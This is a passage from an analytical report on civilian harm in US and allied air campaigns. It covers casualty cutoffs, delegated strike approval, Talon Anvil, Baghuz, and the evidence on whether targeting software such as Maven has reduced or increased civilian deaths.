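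Gersten's unbroken record of approvals supports the Pentagon's view that the cutoff was ineffective. But that record excludes strikes that officers never proposed because they did not think them worth waking a general to approve, and a cutoff is supposed to prevent those strikes. Howard also told Defense Daily that it was generally impractical to produce statistics on how well a single estimating tool reduces casualties. If so, it is unclear how the Pentagon established that the cutoff did not reduce them.

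### Raising the number or lowering the rank

An institution that wants more strikes can change its rules instead of breaking them. The most direct way is to raise the number of expected civilian deaths at which a strike needs senior approval, as the coalition did in 2016 and Israel did in Gaza after October 2023. The officer on duty can then approve a strike that once needed a general's consent, such as one expected to kill eight civilians.

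Letting lower-ranking personnel approve strikes has much the same effect as raising the casualty limit. Stephen Townsend, who commanded the offensive against Islamic State in 2016 and 2017, delegated approval in this way, and civilian deaths rose. But a 2018 review for the Joint Chiefs, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022), found that delegation "did not directly cause any increase". The Soufan Center, a security research group, also reports the finding that delegation was not a major factor.

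The review is weak evidence on this point because, as the legal journal Just Security noted, its opening footnote disclaims any attempt to explain why casualties rose between 2015 and 2017. The word "directly" also leaves out the effect of carrying out more strikes. If delegation lets a force carry out twice as many strikes, each no more dangerous than before, it will kill about twice as many civilians.

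The United States again moved approval of strikes down the chain of command in February 2025, when the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a directive giving commanders more freedom to order air strikes and commando raids outside conventional war zones. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reports that the directive also widened the range of people they could target. Under President Joe Biden, planned strikes outside war zones had gone through the Joint Staff and the executive branch, and had typically targeted the leaders of armed groups.

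Before the 2025 directive, a strike could require approval from seven decision-makers, including the president, according to CBS's summary of a leaked 2013 study of strikes in Yemen and Somalia. They needed two independent forms of intelligence showing that the target belonged to an approved terrorist organisation, a forecast of minimal civilian casualties and no contradictory intelligence. A single objection stopped the operation. It is unclear how many of these conditions survived the directive.

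One reason for the change, according to an official quoted in Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025), was that military leaders thought White House involvement had made them too slow against fleeting targets. A senior defence official acknowledged to CBS that the change could weaken armed groups faster but also raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths. It is unclear how widely the directive applies. Lamothe's *Pentagon relaxes rules on airstrikes, raids, officials say* describes lower approval levels for "many" strikes and raids, but CBS could not establish whether commands outside Africa had received the same order.

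That month the administration also removed the top military lawyers of the army, navy and air force, and Hegseth said there must be no "roadblocks" to a president's orders. Just Security reported that he later told officers at Quantico the military would no longer fight with "stupid rules of engagement".

No published figures isolate the effect of the directive. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) lists no confirmed civilian deaths from Africa Command's 2025 strikes, but three reports were still open.

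### Talon Anvil

In December 2021 the New York Times revealed Talon Anvil, a classified American strike cell in the war against Islamic State. Its staff were commandos from Delta Force, an elite army unit. They worked around the clock in three shifts from 2014 to 2019, choosing buildings, vehicles and groups of people to attack, according to Democracy Now!'s *NYT* (2021). That report's headline puts the number of strikes in the tens of thousands. The New Arab's *Secret US military unit 'killed civilians' in anti-IS operations in Syria, Iraq* says the cell had about 20 people.

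Members of the cell worked from offices in Iraq and Syria, sifting through drone video and tips from Kurdish and Syrian allies. Quay writes in *NYT*, a summary for the magazine The Week, that the highest-ranking enlisted soldier on duty, often a sergeant first class, could order a strike by the cell's own drones or by piloted aircraft. The military was struggling to keep up the pace of strikes, and the cell helped it strike more often.

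The cell avoided the slower checks by calling almost every strike defensive. Vetting a planned offensive strike could take hours, days or weeks, but a strike in self-defence could go ahead at once because the procedure is meant for troops who may die while they wait. The US rules of engagement let a commander respond to a "hostile act" or to "hostile intent", meaning an imminent threat of attack. They also cover allied forces, so a threat to Syrian partners could justify a strike even when no American was in danger.

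The people killed included farmers at harvest, children in the street, fleeing families and villagers sheltering in buildings. Democracy Now! reports that superiors ignored complaints from partners in the military and the CIA. According to Quay, members of the cell apparently also turned drone cameras away after a launch to hide evidence of civilian deaths. No reading of the self-defence rule would justify hiding that evidence. In The Times of Israel's *Covert US army unit tasked with fighting IS repeatedly killed civilians*, a former air force intelligence officer who worked with the cell from 2016 to 2018 called its members "ruthlessly efficient" but said they had made many bad strikes.

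According to Quay, Talon Anvil's strikes caused civilian casualties at ten times the rate of similar operations in Afghanistan. The New Arab attributes that figure to Larry Lewis and applies it to operations in Syria more broadly, so it can't be taken as a measurement of the cell's own record.

Several current and former senior special operations officers denied any widespread pattern of recklessness, and Townsend blamed the "misfortunes of war". Wes Bryant, a retired air force master sergeant who had helped to run strike cells, gave a fuller defence in a piece for the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point. He argued that experienced sergeants are highly trained and that every cell worked under a senior officer who either approved each strike or delegated the power to do so. He also argued that self-defence has no fixed distance limit, because gun trucks closing in on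 friendly troops are a threat while still miles away, and so is artillery within range.

Bryant's description of the rules is compatible with much of what the Times reported. A sergeant can order strikes lawfully if an officer has delegated the authority, and a strike far from the front can be defensive. But a category that stretches to an enemy commander "actively coordinating" future attacks could cover a large part of any war. (Bryant later assessed civilian harm for the Pentagon, and in 2025 warned about the planned staff cuts, in the Daily Herald's *Pentagon moves to gut operations focused on reducing civilian harm*.)

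By late 2018, Task Force 9, the secret special operations unit in charge of American ground operations in Syria, was claiming self-defence for about 80 per cent of the air strikes it called in. Yet its soldiers usually only advised local forces and stayed well behind the front. This comes from a Times investigation republished by Firstpost as *How the US hid an airstrike that killed dozens of civilians* (2021).

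A former officer of the task force told the Times that CIA officers had reported about ten incidents in which the task force hit targets knowing that civilians would die. The officer also said the Pentagon's inspector general judged all the strikes legal. The task force's partners were fighting a ground offensive, so many of the claims that strikes were defending them may have been genuine. To find out, investigators would need to check each strike log against the position of the nearest friendly troops and the threat they faced.

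### Baghuz and the counting of civilians

The task force classified one of the deadliest strikes of the war as self-defence. On 18 March 2019 the last Islamic State fighters were trapped with their families in a camp at Baghuz, in eastern Syria. They counterattacked before dawn, and at about 10 a.m. Syrian allies reported that the fighters might overrun them. A task force officer saw no civilians in a drone's standard-definition video and ordered the strike.

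A high-definition drone was over the same spot. Its operators in Qatar did not know a strike was coming, and Central Command says the task force did not know about the drone. Its video showed women and children huddled by a riverbank, and two or three armed men who did not appear to be attacking anyone. A jet bombed the crowd and then the survivors. The Times reported one 500-pound bomb and two 2,000-pound bombs. Central Command later corrected its own account to three 500-pound bombs, according to Just Security's *Centcom's Full Statement on Baghuz Strike, Annotated*.

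An air force lawyer, Dean Korsak, reported the strike, which killed dozens of people beside a riverbank, as a possible war crime the same day. He warned that the unit seemed to be adding details to the strike log to justify the claim of self-defence. General Michael Garrett, who reviewed the case for the defence secretary, rejected the allegations in U.S. Army Forces Command's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident that Occurred on 18 March 2019* (2022). Garrett found that the officer had acted within defensive rules of engagement authorised by the president and had repeatedly received confirmation that no civilians were there. The review criticised late and incomplete reporting but found no attempt at concealment.

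The number of civilians killed at Baghuz depends on who is counted as a civilian. In November 2021 Central Command said that 80 people had died: 16 fighters, four civilians, and 60 others whose status was unclear, partly because women and children in Islamic State sometimes took up arms. Garrett's investigation counted 52 enemy dead, according to the US government broadcaster Voice of America. According to Inkstick's *The Failures of the Baghuz Strike Investigation*, officials told the Times that the military had classed every adult male at the site as a fighter, armed or not. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2022) argues that such a method violates the law, which requires evidence that a man belongs to the enemy's forces or is taking part in the fighting.

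At Baghuz this classification came after the strike, but applying it beforehand would lower the estimate. Suppose a house contains one known fighter, four other men and seven women and children. The collateral damage estimate for killing everyone inside is 11. If the staff assume that all the men are fighters, the estimate drops to seven, below a cutoff of ten, even though the strike would kill the same 12 people. The strike would also seem more valuable, because the staff would expect it to kill five fighters instead of one.

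The Pentagon's stated policy is stricter than that. It told Savage that people who merely provide services to an armed group are non-combatants, and this generally also applies to the analysis before a strike. But leaders can also change how a whole group is classified. In 2025 President Donald Trump "determined" that drug-smuggling cartels were non-state armed groups at war with the United States, according to a notice quoted by Lawfare. The count of zero civilian deaths from the boat strikes rests on that decision, which the staff preparing an individual strike cannot revisit.

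### How a cutoff biases accurate estimates

A cutoff can make forecasts misleading even if the staff are honest and their method is right on average. In an invented example, half of the strikes that staff propose would each kill eight civilians, and the other half would each kill 16. Each estimate is equally likely to be half the true number, exactly right, or one and a half times the true number. Strikes go ahead if the estimate is ten or fewer civilian deaths.

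A strike that would kill eight people receives an estimate of four, eight or 12, and is approved if the estimate is four or eight. A strike that would kill 16 receives an estimate of eight, 16 or 24, and is approved only if the estimate is eight. The approved strikes have estimates of four, eight and eight, an average of 6.7, but they kill eight, eight and 16 people, an average of 10.7. The cutoff removed both estimates that were too high and kept both that were too low.

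The next step is to calculate the expected deaths from a pair of strikes, one of each kind, under different rules.

| Rule | Strikes approved per pair | Average estimate | Average deaths per strike | Deaths per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of 10 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Cutoff of 10, with a second estimate after a refusal | 1.4 | 6.8 | 11.1 | 16.0 |
| Cutoff of 20 | 1.7 | 9.6 | 11.2 | 18.7 |
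| No cutoff | 2.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 24.0 |

With perfect estimates, a cutoff of ten would allow only the smaller strike, and eight people would die. Letting the staff try again after a refusal raises the toll from 10.7 to 16, two-thirds of the way to the toll with a doubled cutoff. Yet the average estimate in the approved files hardly changes, so an inspector who read only those files would see almost nothing wrong.

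The example assumes that errors are proportional to the true harm, that a second estimate is independent of the first, and that a refused strike never happens. It also leaves out the value of the target. Real second estimates usually draw on much of the same intelligence, which makes them less likely to overturn a refusal by chance. But a staff that wants the strike may make a reversal more likely by changing only the assumptions that lower the estimate. Planners also have good reasons to try again, as they did at Hawija, because a smaller bomb can save lives.

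Testing for this bias would require the first estimate for every proposed strike, every later revision, the decision and an on-the-ground count of the dead. Refused strikes leave no dead to count, but strikes above the cutoff that a higher authority approved, like those Gersten requested, would provide some of the missing data. In the example, candidates above a cutoff of ten have an average estimate of 17.3 deaths but would kill an average of only 13.3 people. If real strikes above the cutoff also killed fewer people than forecast while those below it killed more, selection would be the likely cause. If both groups killed more than forecast, the method itself would be underestimating deaths. A cluster of revised estimates just under the cutoff would suggest that staff were revising estimates to get below it.

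### Why a limit per strike does not limit the total

A cutoff of ten expected deaths per strike permits up to a thousand expected deaths over a hundred strikes. In the invented example, doubling the cutoff raises the average deaths per strike only from 10.7 to 11.2, so most of the extra deaths come from the additional strikes that the higher cutoff allows.

Civilian deaths can add up over a campaign even when the average per strike is low. In the war against Islamic State, the coalition's headquarters, CJTF-OIR (2019), counted 34,464 strikes from August 2014 to March 2019 and assessed that they had killed at least 1,291 civilians. That is about one death for every 27 strikes, an average that would satisfy almost any limit on a single strike. The true toll was probably much higher.

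The law does not limit total civilian harm across a campaign, because commanders normally apply proportionality to one attack at a time. Each of a thousand strikes may offer enough military advantage to justify its own expected harm. As a campaign continues, a force may run out of its most valuable targets and attack lesser ones. If the casualty cutoff stays the same, the force can then accept as many civilian deaths per strike for a smaller military gain.

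A limit per strike is better suited to preventing single disasters than many small losses. Three strikes caused all the civilian deaths that the Pentagon confirmed in Yemen in 2025, including one on the port of Ras Isa that killed 80 people. A limit would have sent that strike to a higher authority if the staff had forecast a death toll close to the actual one. It would not have prevented a thousand strikes that each killed one person. That kind of harm grows when drones, larger staffs or targeting software let a force attack more often.

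## What do AI tools add, and have they reduced civilian harm?

Targeting software can let a force strike more often, and it can also make each strike safer for civilians. Whether total civilian harm rises or falls depends on which effect is larger. Armed forces and their suppliers have released many figures on speed but hardly any on civilian harm.

Much of the software in a targeting headquarters follows rules that somebody wrote, and is not AI. Such a program might check whether anything on the no-strike list is within 200 metres of a proposed target and, if so, print a warning. When the warning is wrong, a programmer can trace it to a faulty rule or an outdated record. A machine-learning system learns its rules from examples, such as thousands of images that people have labelled "truck" or "tank". It can do jobs that nobody knows how to write rules for, but its mistakes are hard to trace,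 and it may do badly on images unlike the examples. Large language models, which learn from huge collections of text, are also machine-learning systems.

### Six jobs for the software

| Function | Input | Output | Typical error | Kind of software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects in imagery | Drone video, satellite and radar images | A labelled box around each object | Missing an object or mislabelling it | Machine learning |
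| Merging databases | Sensor feeds, intelligence reports, maps | One shared map | Showing an old record as current, or joining records of two different places | Mostly ordinary |
| Ranking targets | Candidate targets and what is known about them | An ordered list | Placing a harmless candidate high because it resembles past targets | Either |
| Matching weapons to targets | A target, plus the available aircraft, guns and munitions | A ranked set of options | Favouring a fast option over a safer one | Mostly ordinary |
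| Estimating who is present | Population tables, video, movement data | An expected number of people | Missing people indoors or recent arrivals | Either |
| Summarising the civilian surroundings | Reports and databases on hospitals, water, power and housing | A map layer or a written summary | Leaving out a site, or inventing a fact | Ordinary databases, increasingly with a language model |

Machine learning is most needed for object detection, but after a correct detection, people must still do the hardest part of positive identification. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's main programme for AI in targeting, spotted a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) takes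 this account from a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. A survivor, Barakat, said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and people misjudged what it was doing there. Better detection gives people more chances to make this kind of mistake.

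Merging databases is less glamorous but probably saves more time. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes analysts who used to carry printouts between terminals that could not exchange data. Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that analysts spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. But a map built from merged databases can mislead analysts if it doesn't show the age of each record. A building that was a barracks five years ago and is now a school may look just like a barracks that an analyst confirmed this morning.

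Software can rank possible targets by a rule, such as "rocket launchers first", or by their resemblance to known targets. Israel's Lavender system used the second method, scoring people for apparent links to Hamas. This method carries over any mistakes in the list of known targets. If analysts wrongly marked some civilian drivers as fighters, the software will give similar people higher scores.

CSIS describes Pentagon demonstrations of matching weapons to targets, in which a user compares aircraft by time to strike, distance and fuel. A program that sorts by time will put the nearest armed aircraft first, even if another with a smaller bomb is ten minutes away. A force could add expected civilian deaths to the comparison, but someone would have to decide how much weight to give them.

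Analysts can estimate how many people are present simply by multiplying floor area by a standard population density. Machine learning could improve on this by counting people in video or learning how a district empties at night. It would not detect the families indoors at Tokhar unless other data showed that they had moved.

### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones and satellites collected far more imagery than analysts could watch. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over its work. The name Maven now covers both a set of detection algorithms that label objects in imagery and the Maven Smart System, the platform on which people view those labels alongside other data and act on them. Accuracy figures for the algorithms do not measure how accurate the platform is, let alone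 the strikes.

The platform marks a possible target with a yellow box on live video or a satellite image. Blue boxes mark friendly forces or no-strike zones, according to the online encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. A user reviews the label, compares the available weapons, sends the strike for approval and watches the result. CSIS counts 179 data sources feeding the version that US Central Command used in 2024. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that the platform had more than 100,000 users by September 2026. The Pentagon's AI chief said it had also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

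The best evidence on speed comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the army's 18th Airborne Corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq invasion. Much of the older cell's effort was surely drudgery. But if its members spent even Cukor's 3 per cent of their time on analysis, 2,000 of them did the work of 60 full-time analysts. The new cell has the time of only 20 people for analysis, even if the software does all the data gathering. On these rough numbers, the time people spend thinking about each target has fallen by at least two-thirds.

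The larger claims about speed need care. Probasco describes a thousand targeting decisions an hour as something army leaders hoped to reach, and the count includes decisions to dismiss a target. By March 2026, Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) was presenting the same number as something Maven could already do. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, puts the system's capacity at around 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 a day afterward. These figures count all the targets that pass through the system, including any wrong ones.

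In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. Maven's help could have ranged from finding a launcher that no analyst had seen to displaying a building that had been on a list for years. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command also used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Maven. According to CSIS, such models let staff question the data in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft courses of action.

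The Pentagon later told its suppliers to remove Claude, after Anthropic refused to lift restrictions on surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A replacement model might make different mistakes even if the interface stayed the same, so the Pentagon would have to test the whole system again.

Outsiders cannot yet tell which strikes depended on the software, and the military may not be able to either. In February 2024 US aircraft hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer later said machine learning had helped find targets for the strikes. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing near a parked car, and the military accepted responsibility for his death. When Airwars asked whether AI had played a part, a spokesperson first replied that there was no indication of it "at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson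 then undermined that answer by saying the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes its technology officer had described.

### How accurate is Maven?

The earliest published figure is also the most favourable. In December 2017 the Maven team took its first algorithm to the Middle East to label video from ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. After a week the algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

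The models were much less accurate in unfamiliar surroundings. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan had only a 30 per cent rate in the Philippines, where the background was jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms had trouble with snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of work by Airwars and The Intercept on the news site Bot Mutiny, cites Manson as writing that the first generation of models scored below 30 per cent, and at times below 10, in new terrain under uncertain conditions.

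Even a well-documented percentage can mislead, because one number can't show both how many real targets the software misses and how many of the objects it flags are not targets. Suppose a detector watches 1,000 vehicles, ten of which are rocket launchers. It flags eight of the launchers and 5 per cent of the other vehicles, or about 50. Its makers could truthfully advertise that it classified 95 per cent of the vehicles correctly and found 80 per cent of the launchers. But about 50 of the 58 flagged vehicles would be harmless, so an analyst who trusted every flag would be wrong about six times out of seven.

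Some of the figures quoted for Maven's accuracy are not usable. In March 2026 Airwars wrote that it can fall below 30 per cent in desert terrain like western Iraq, but Airwars gave no source, and the claim fits poorly with the 70 per cent figure for Afghanistan. Another popular comparison puts Maven's accuracy at about 60 per cent and that of army analysts at 84 per cent. This is more plausible but is usually quoted without a test date, a description of the images or a rate of false alarms.

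All these numbers are for old software. CSIS considers Maven's performance much improved since the 2023 and 2024 exercises, which is very likely true given the general progress in AI. But its account, which draws on unpublished Palantir documents, contains no accuracy figure for the version used against Iran. CSIS also asserts that the platform speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The staffing figures from Scarlet Dragon support the claim about speed, but evidence for the claim about rigor and judgment would have to include the number of wrong targets.

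### Tools built to protect civilians

The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a small Pentagon office, has tried to use the same technology for a different purpose. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) describes two projects from the year ending in September 2025.

The first is a civilian layer for Maven. It adds information about the civilian environment to the map that operational staff already use, in a form that supports both targeting and civil affairs work. This placement is sensible because an officer planning a strike is more likely to notice a clinic on the targeting screen than in a separate report by another branch of the staff. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* reports that a defence official told The Intercept the layer gave civilians a "better layer of protection",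 but offered no measurements to support this.

The second project is an AI assistant. The centre loaded its guidance on civilian harm into AskSage, the army's general AI platform, so that staff could analyse data about the civilian environment quickly during operations. It then worked with a company to connect a pilot version to Maven. At the 2025 Scarlet Dragon exercise, the pilot cut the time civil affairs staff needed to validate civilian information by 97 per cent. Three other army corps asked for access. By then the centre was shrinking from about 40 people to nine.

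The Intercept reported the result as a 97 per cent cut in the time to produce civilian assessments, a broader claim than the one in the Pentagon's report. Confirming that a clinic is still open is only one step in working out what a strike would do to its patients.

A 97 per cent reduction turns ten hours of work into 18 minutes, but the Pentagon's report doesn't give the starting time, the number of records or the number of errors. The missing error count matters most because the purpose of validation is to catch errors, and a program that approved every record instantly would save even more time while catching none. A fair test would be to plant known mistakes in the data, such as a school that has moved or a hospital with the wrong coordinates, and have staff look for them with and without the assistant. The army could do this at the next exercise for very little money.

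The same report also calls the lack of a realistic civilian environment a "ubiquitous gap" in military exercises. An assistant that does well in a simulated city, where records are tidy and nobody flees, may do much worse in a real one.

The speed could still save lives. In a dynamic strike, the staff may have ten minutes, so a check that takes ten hours will not happen. An imperfect check that takes 18 minutes could at least begin before the strike, and one that takes two minutes could finish. The benefit depends on how often the quick check is wrong and whether a warning from it would stop the attack.

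### The case for AI as protection

Larry Lewis, who has long urged the Pentagon to calibrate its casualty estimates, wrote *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) with Andrew Ilachinski. The optimistic view, as their title suggests, is that militaries can use AI to reduce civilian harm. The causes of past deaths help explain this view.

Failure to detect civilians accounted for most of the deaths and injuries at the sites Khan visited in Iraq and Syria. Software can process every second of every video feed without fatigue, and might have recognised the child in Ramadi whom a team mistook for a heavy object. It could compare live video with the assumptions in the collateral damage estimate and raise an alarm when a market fills with people. It could also warn a crew a few seconds sooner that someone is walking towards the target, while there is still time to steer the weapon away.

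AI might also help after a strike, because investigators in a large war could not examine every incident one at a time. A study commissioned by the Pentagon's civilian protection centre recommends using AI to analyse the data and feeding the results back into planning. This would provide some of the comparison between forecasts and outcomes that Lewis has been asking for since 2010.

The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey, citing Lewis and Ilachinski, accepts that AI tools can help to prevent violations of the law of war. But in *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), Dorsey is more worried about their effect on the commander's judgement.

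Dorsey notes that the proportionality rule contains no formula, but military staffs have turned more and more of the judgment into numbers, such as blast radii, casualty estimates, risk scores and casualty cutoffs. AI can produce these numbers much faster and for many more targets. A commander who receives hundreds of them may accept them without weighing each case. The decision could then be "algorithmically justified" and still unlawful. Dorsey also rejects the common assurance that errors in a decision-support system hardly matter because a person will catch them, arguing that the system influences how that person thinks.

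Long before militaries used machine learning, the American military in Vietnam scored villages on a computerised Hamlet Evaluation System to measure its progress. Officials manipulated some of the inputs, and the scores poorly reflected conditions on the ground.

### Testing the two arguments against each other

The strike at al-Jadida fits poorly with Dorsey's concern that numbers displace human judgement. The officer who approved the strike had no up-to-date casualty estimate for the building. Having one might have informed his judgement and would not have displaced it.

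The Hawija strike is a difficult case for those who expect AI tools to reduce civilian harm. The planners' forecast of zero deaths left out the explosion of the bomb factory, and faster software would only have produced the same forecast sooner.

So a commander can use a number to inform their judgement or to replace it, and replacement is more likely when the number omits something important and the commander has no time to ask what. Dorsey's argument is therefore strongest for a headquarters that handles hundreds of targets a day, and weaker for a single planned strike with a lawyer present. It also has little bearing on a mistaken target, where a warning that the building was a school would have been useful.

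Experiments are needed to test how people respond to such outputs, and Dorsey's policy note describes risks without measuring them. The optimistic case has a similar gap, because it is mostly about what software could do if an armed force built it to protect civilians and followed its output.

Every detector needs a setting for how strong the evidence must be before it raises an alert. If software that looks for civilians is set to be very sensitive, it will sometimes stop a strike because it mistook a goat for a person, but if it is set to be less sensitive, it will miss some children. Software that looks for targets has the same kind of setting, and making it more sensitive produces more targets. A headquarters that wants fewer limits and is under pressure to strike more will be tempted to make the target detector more sensitive and the civilian detector less so. Both adjustments would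 look like routine tuning, and neither would require a change in the rules of engagement.

If software cuts the work on each target from an hour to ten minutes, staff can spend the other fifty minutes looking for civilians or processing five more targets. Early figures from Maven (one-hundredth of the staff in exercises and ten times the targets in Iran) suggest that the US military has mostly chosen fewer people and more targets.

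### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars and The Intercept released the only published attempt to compare civilian harm before and after a military AI tool arrived, on 18 November 2026. Manson's book revealed that Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by US special forces, in December 2017. Shabibi compared alleged US strikes there in Somalia in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the counts.

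| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Alleged strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike (calculated from the rows above) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 are due to a higher death rate per strike.

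The increase in strikes is too large to be explained by chance, but the rise in civilian harm per strike is less certain. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. By a rough calculation, if the underlying risk had not changed, chance would produce a gap between the two rates at least this large about one time in four.

The records have weaknesses too. Africa Command, which runs US operations in Somalia, had admitted only two civilian deaths there by February 2020, according to The Intercept (2020), so the analysis has to rely on local reports. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts the civilian toll from declared or likely US actions since 2007 at 91 to 167. The new analysis has a minimum of 104 for four years alone, so it seems to include strikes with a weaker link to the United States. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom,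 gathered much of the pre-2019 data, so some of the change could come from different recording in the last of the four years.

A much bigger problem is that the rules changed at almost the same time as the technology. In the spring of 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces there had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration dropped that standard, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and relied more on private contractors.

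Those changes could explain the whole increase even if Maven had no effect. Amnesty International blamed the looser rules for fatal mistakes and misidentification in Somalia, though Africa Command rejected its findings (The Intercept, 2019). Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* counts 276 American strikes and ground operations there in Trump's first term, against 67 under the two previous presidents. Maven was also meant to find more targets faster, so the tool and the policy both made more strikes possible. Each may have increased the other's effect, since looser rules lead to few extra strikes if a force has run out of targets.

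Shabibi recognises these other causes and does not claim that Maven caused the deaths. She concludes only that no evidence supports advocates' claims that introducing AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The counts justify that conclusion, though they don't rule out a modest benefit hidden by the change of rules. Somalia should also have been a favourable place for the software, because the Maven team had first trained its algorithms on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. But the team may have been less careful there. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

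Dividing the four years differently would help separate the effect of the rules from that of the software. From spring to December 2017, US forces in Somalia had the looser rules but not yet Maven. If the toll per strike rose in those months and then stayed level, the rules would be the more likely cause. A second rise after December would point to the software or something else that changed that winter. The answer would still be tentative because there were so few strikes between spring and December.

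Comparing Somalia with other wars would be no simpler. Maven reached Iraq and Syria in the same month, just after the battles for Mosul and Raqqa had ended. Comparing civilian deaths there before and after its arrival would probably show a steep drop, but it would be just as wrong to attribute that drop to Maven.

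## Do people check the machine's answer or follow it?

People who defend targeting software usually say that a person will catch its mistakes. To do so, that person must notice that an answer is wrong and have the time and standing to reject it. An analyst who doubts that a vehicle is a rocket launcher can look at the video again. It is harder for a commander to check whether twelve civilian deaths would be acceptable, because there is no similar evidence to look at and specialists who consider the same case disagree.

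### Expert judgement without a machine

Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable protection*, tested how reliably people apply the proportionality rule. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, they surveyed 289 academics from 11 countries who specialise in the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. Each participant considered two wartime scenarios and was asked how much civilian harm would be legitimate.

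The academics and officers understood the principle, and their answers, unlike the laypeople's, changed with the facts that ought to matter. But neither group reached reasonable agreement on how much harm would be excessive. Sulitzeanu-Kenan explained that turning military value into a permitted number of deaths requires an exchange rate between the two, which the experts could not supply.

When asked about hypothetical strikes before 2020, Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. Those answers are weak evidence about decisions in Gaza after October 2023. Politics may also affect such judgements. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2024) describes an experiment on targeted killing in which the judgements of 331 lawyers and legal academics depended on their ideology as well as on the facts.

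In a follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, three of the researchers argue that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute concludes that if nobody can agree on the number, armed forces should focus on the steps they take before an attack and on investigating the harm afterwards.

Cohen's advice makes the staff's checks more important, and software is changing those checks. Researchers could not measure the accuracy of a program that labelled strikes "proportionate" or "excessive", because the experts would not agree on the correct labels. The experiments closest to targeting mostly use tasks with a right answer, such as telling a friendly aircraft from an enemy one.

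### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, more than the machine's accuracy warrants. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong output, for example by bombing a truck that the software has mislabelled as a rocket launcher. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, for example by not checking for a clinic near the target because the map shows none.

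The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting output that deserves trust. A commander who overrides a correct warning about civilians may be showing this aversion, so more scepticism towards software does not always make civilians safer.

How much a person should trust a machine depends on how accurate it is compared with them. Suppose an analyst who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees with a program about whether a vehicle is a launcher, and the two make their mistakes independently. If the program is right 90 per cent of the time, it will be right in about four out of five disagreements, so the analyst should accept its answer. If the program is right only half the time, the analyst will be right in 70 per cent of disagreements and should keep their own answer.

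The analyst therefore needs to know how well the program does this task in this place. An analyst who had learned in Afghanistan how far to trust Maven's early models would have trusted them far too much in the Philippines, where they were much less accurate.

### Cadets and the public

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds, each participant completed ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds, in which the aircraft's features were partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, the participant then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the participant could change their answer.

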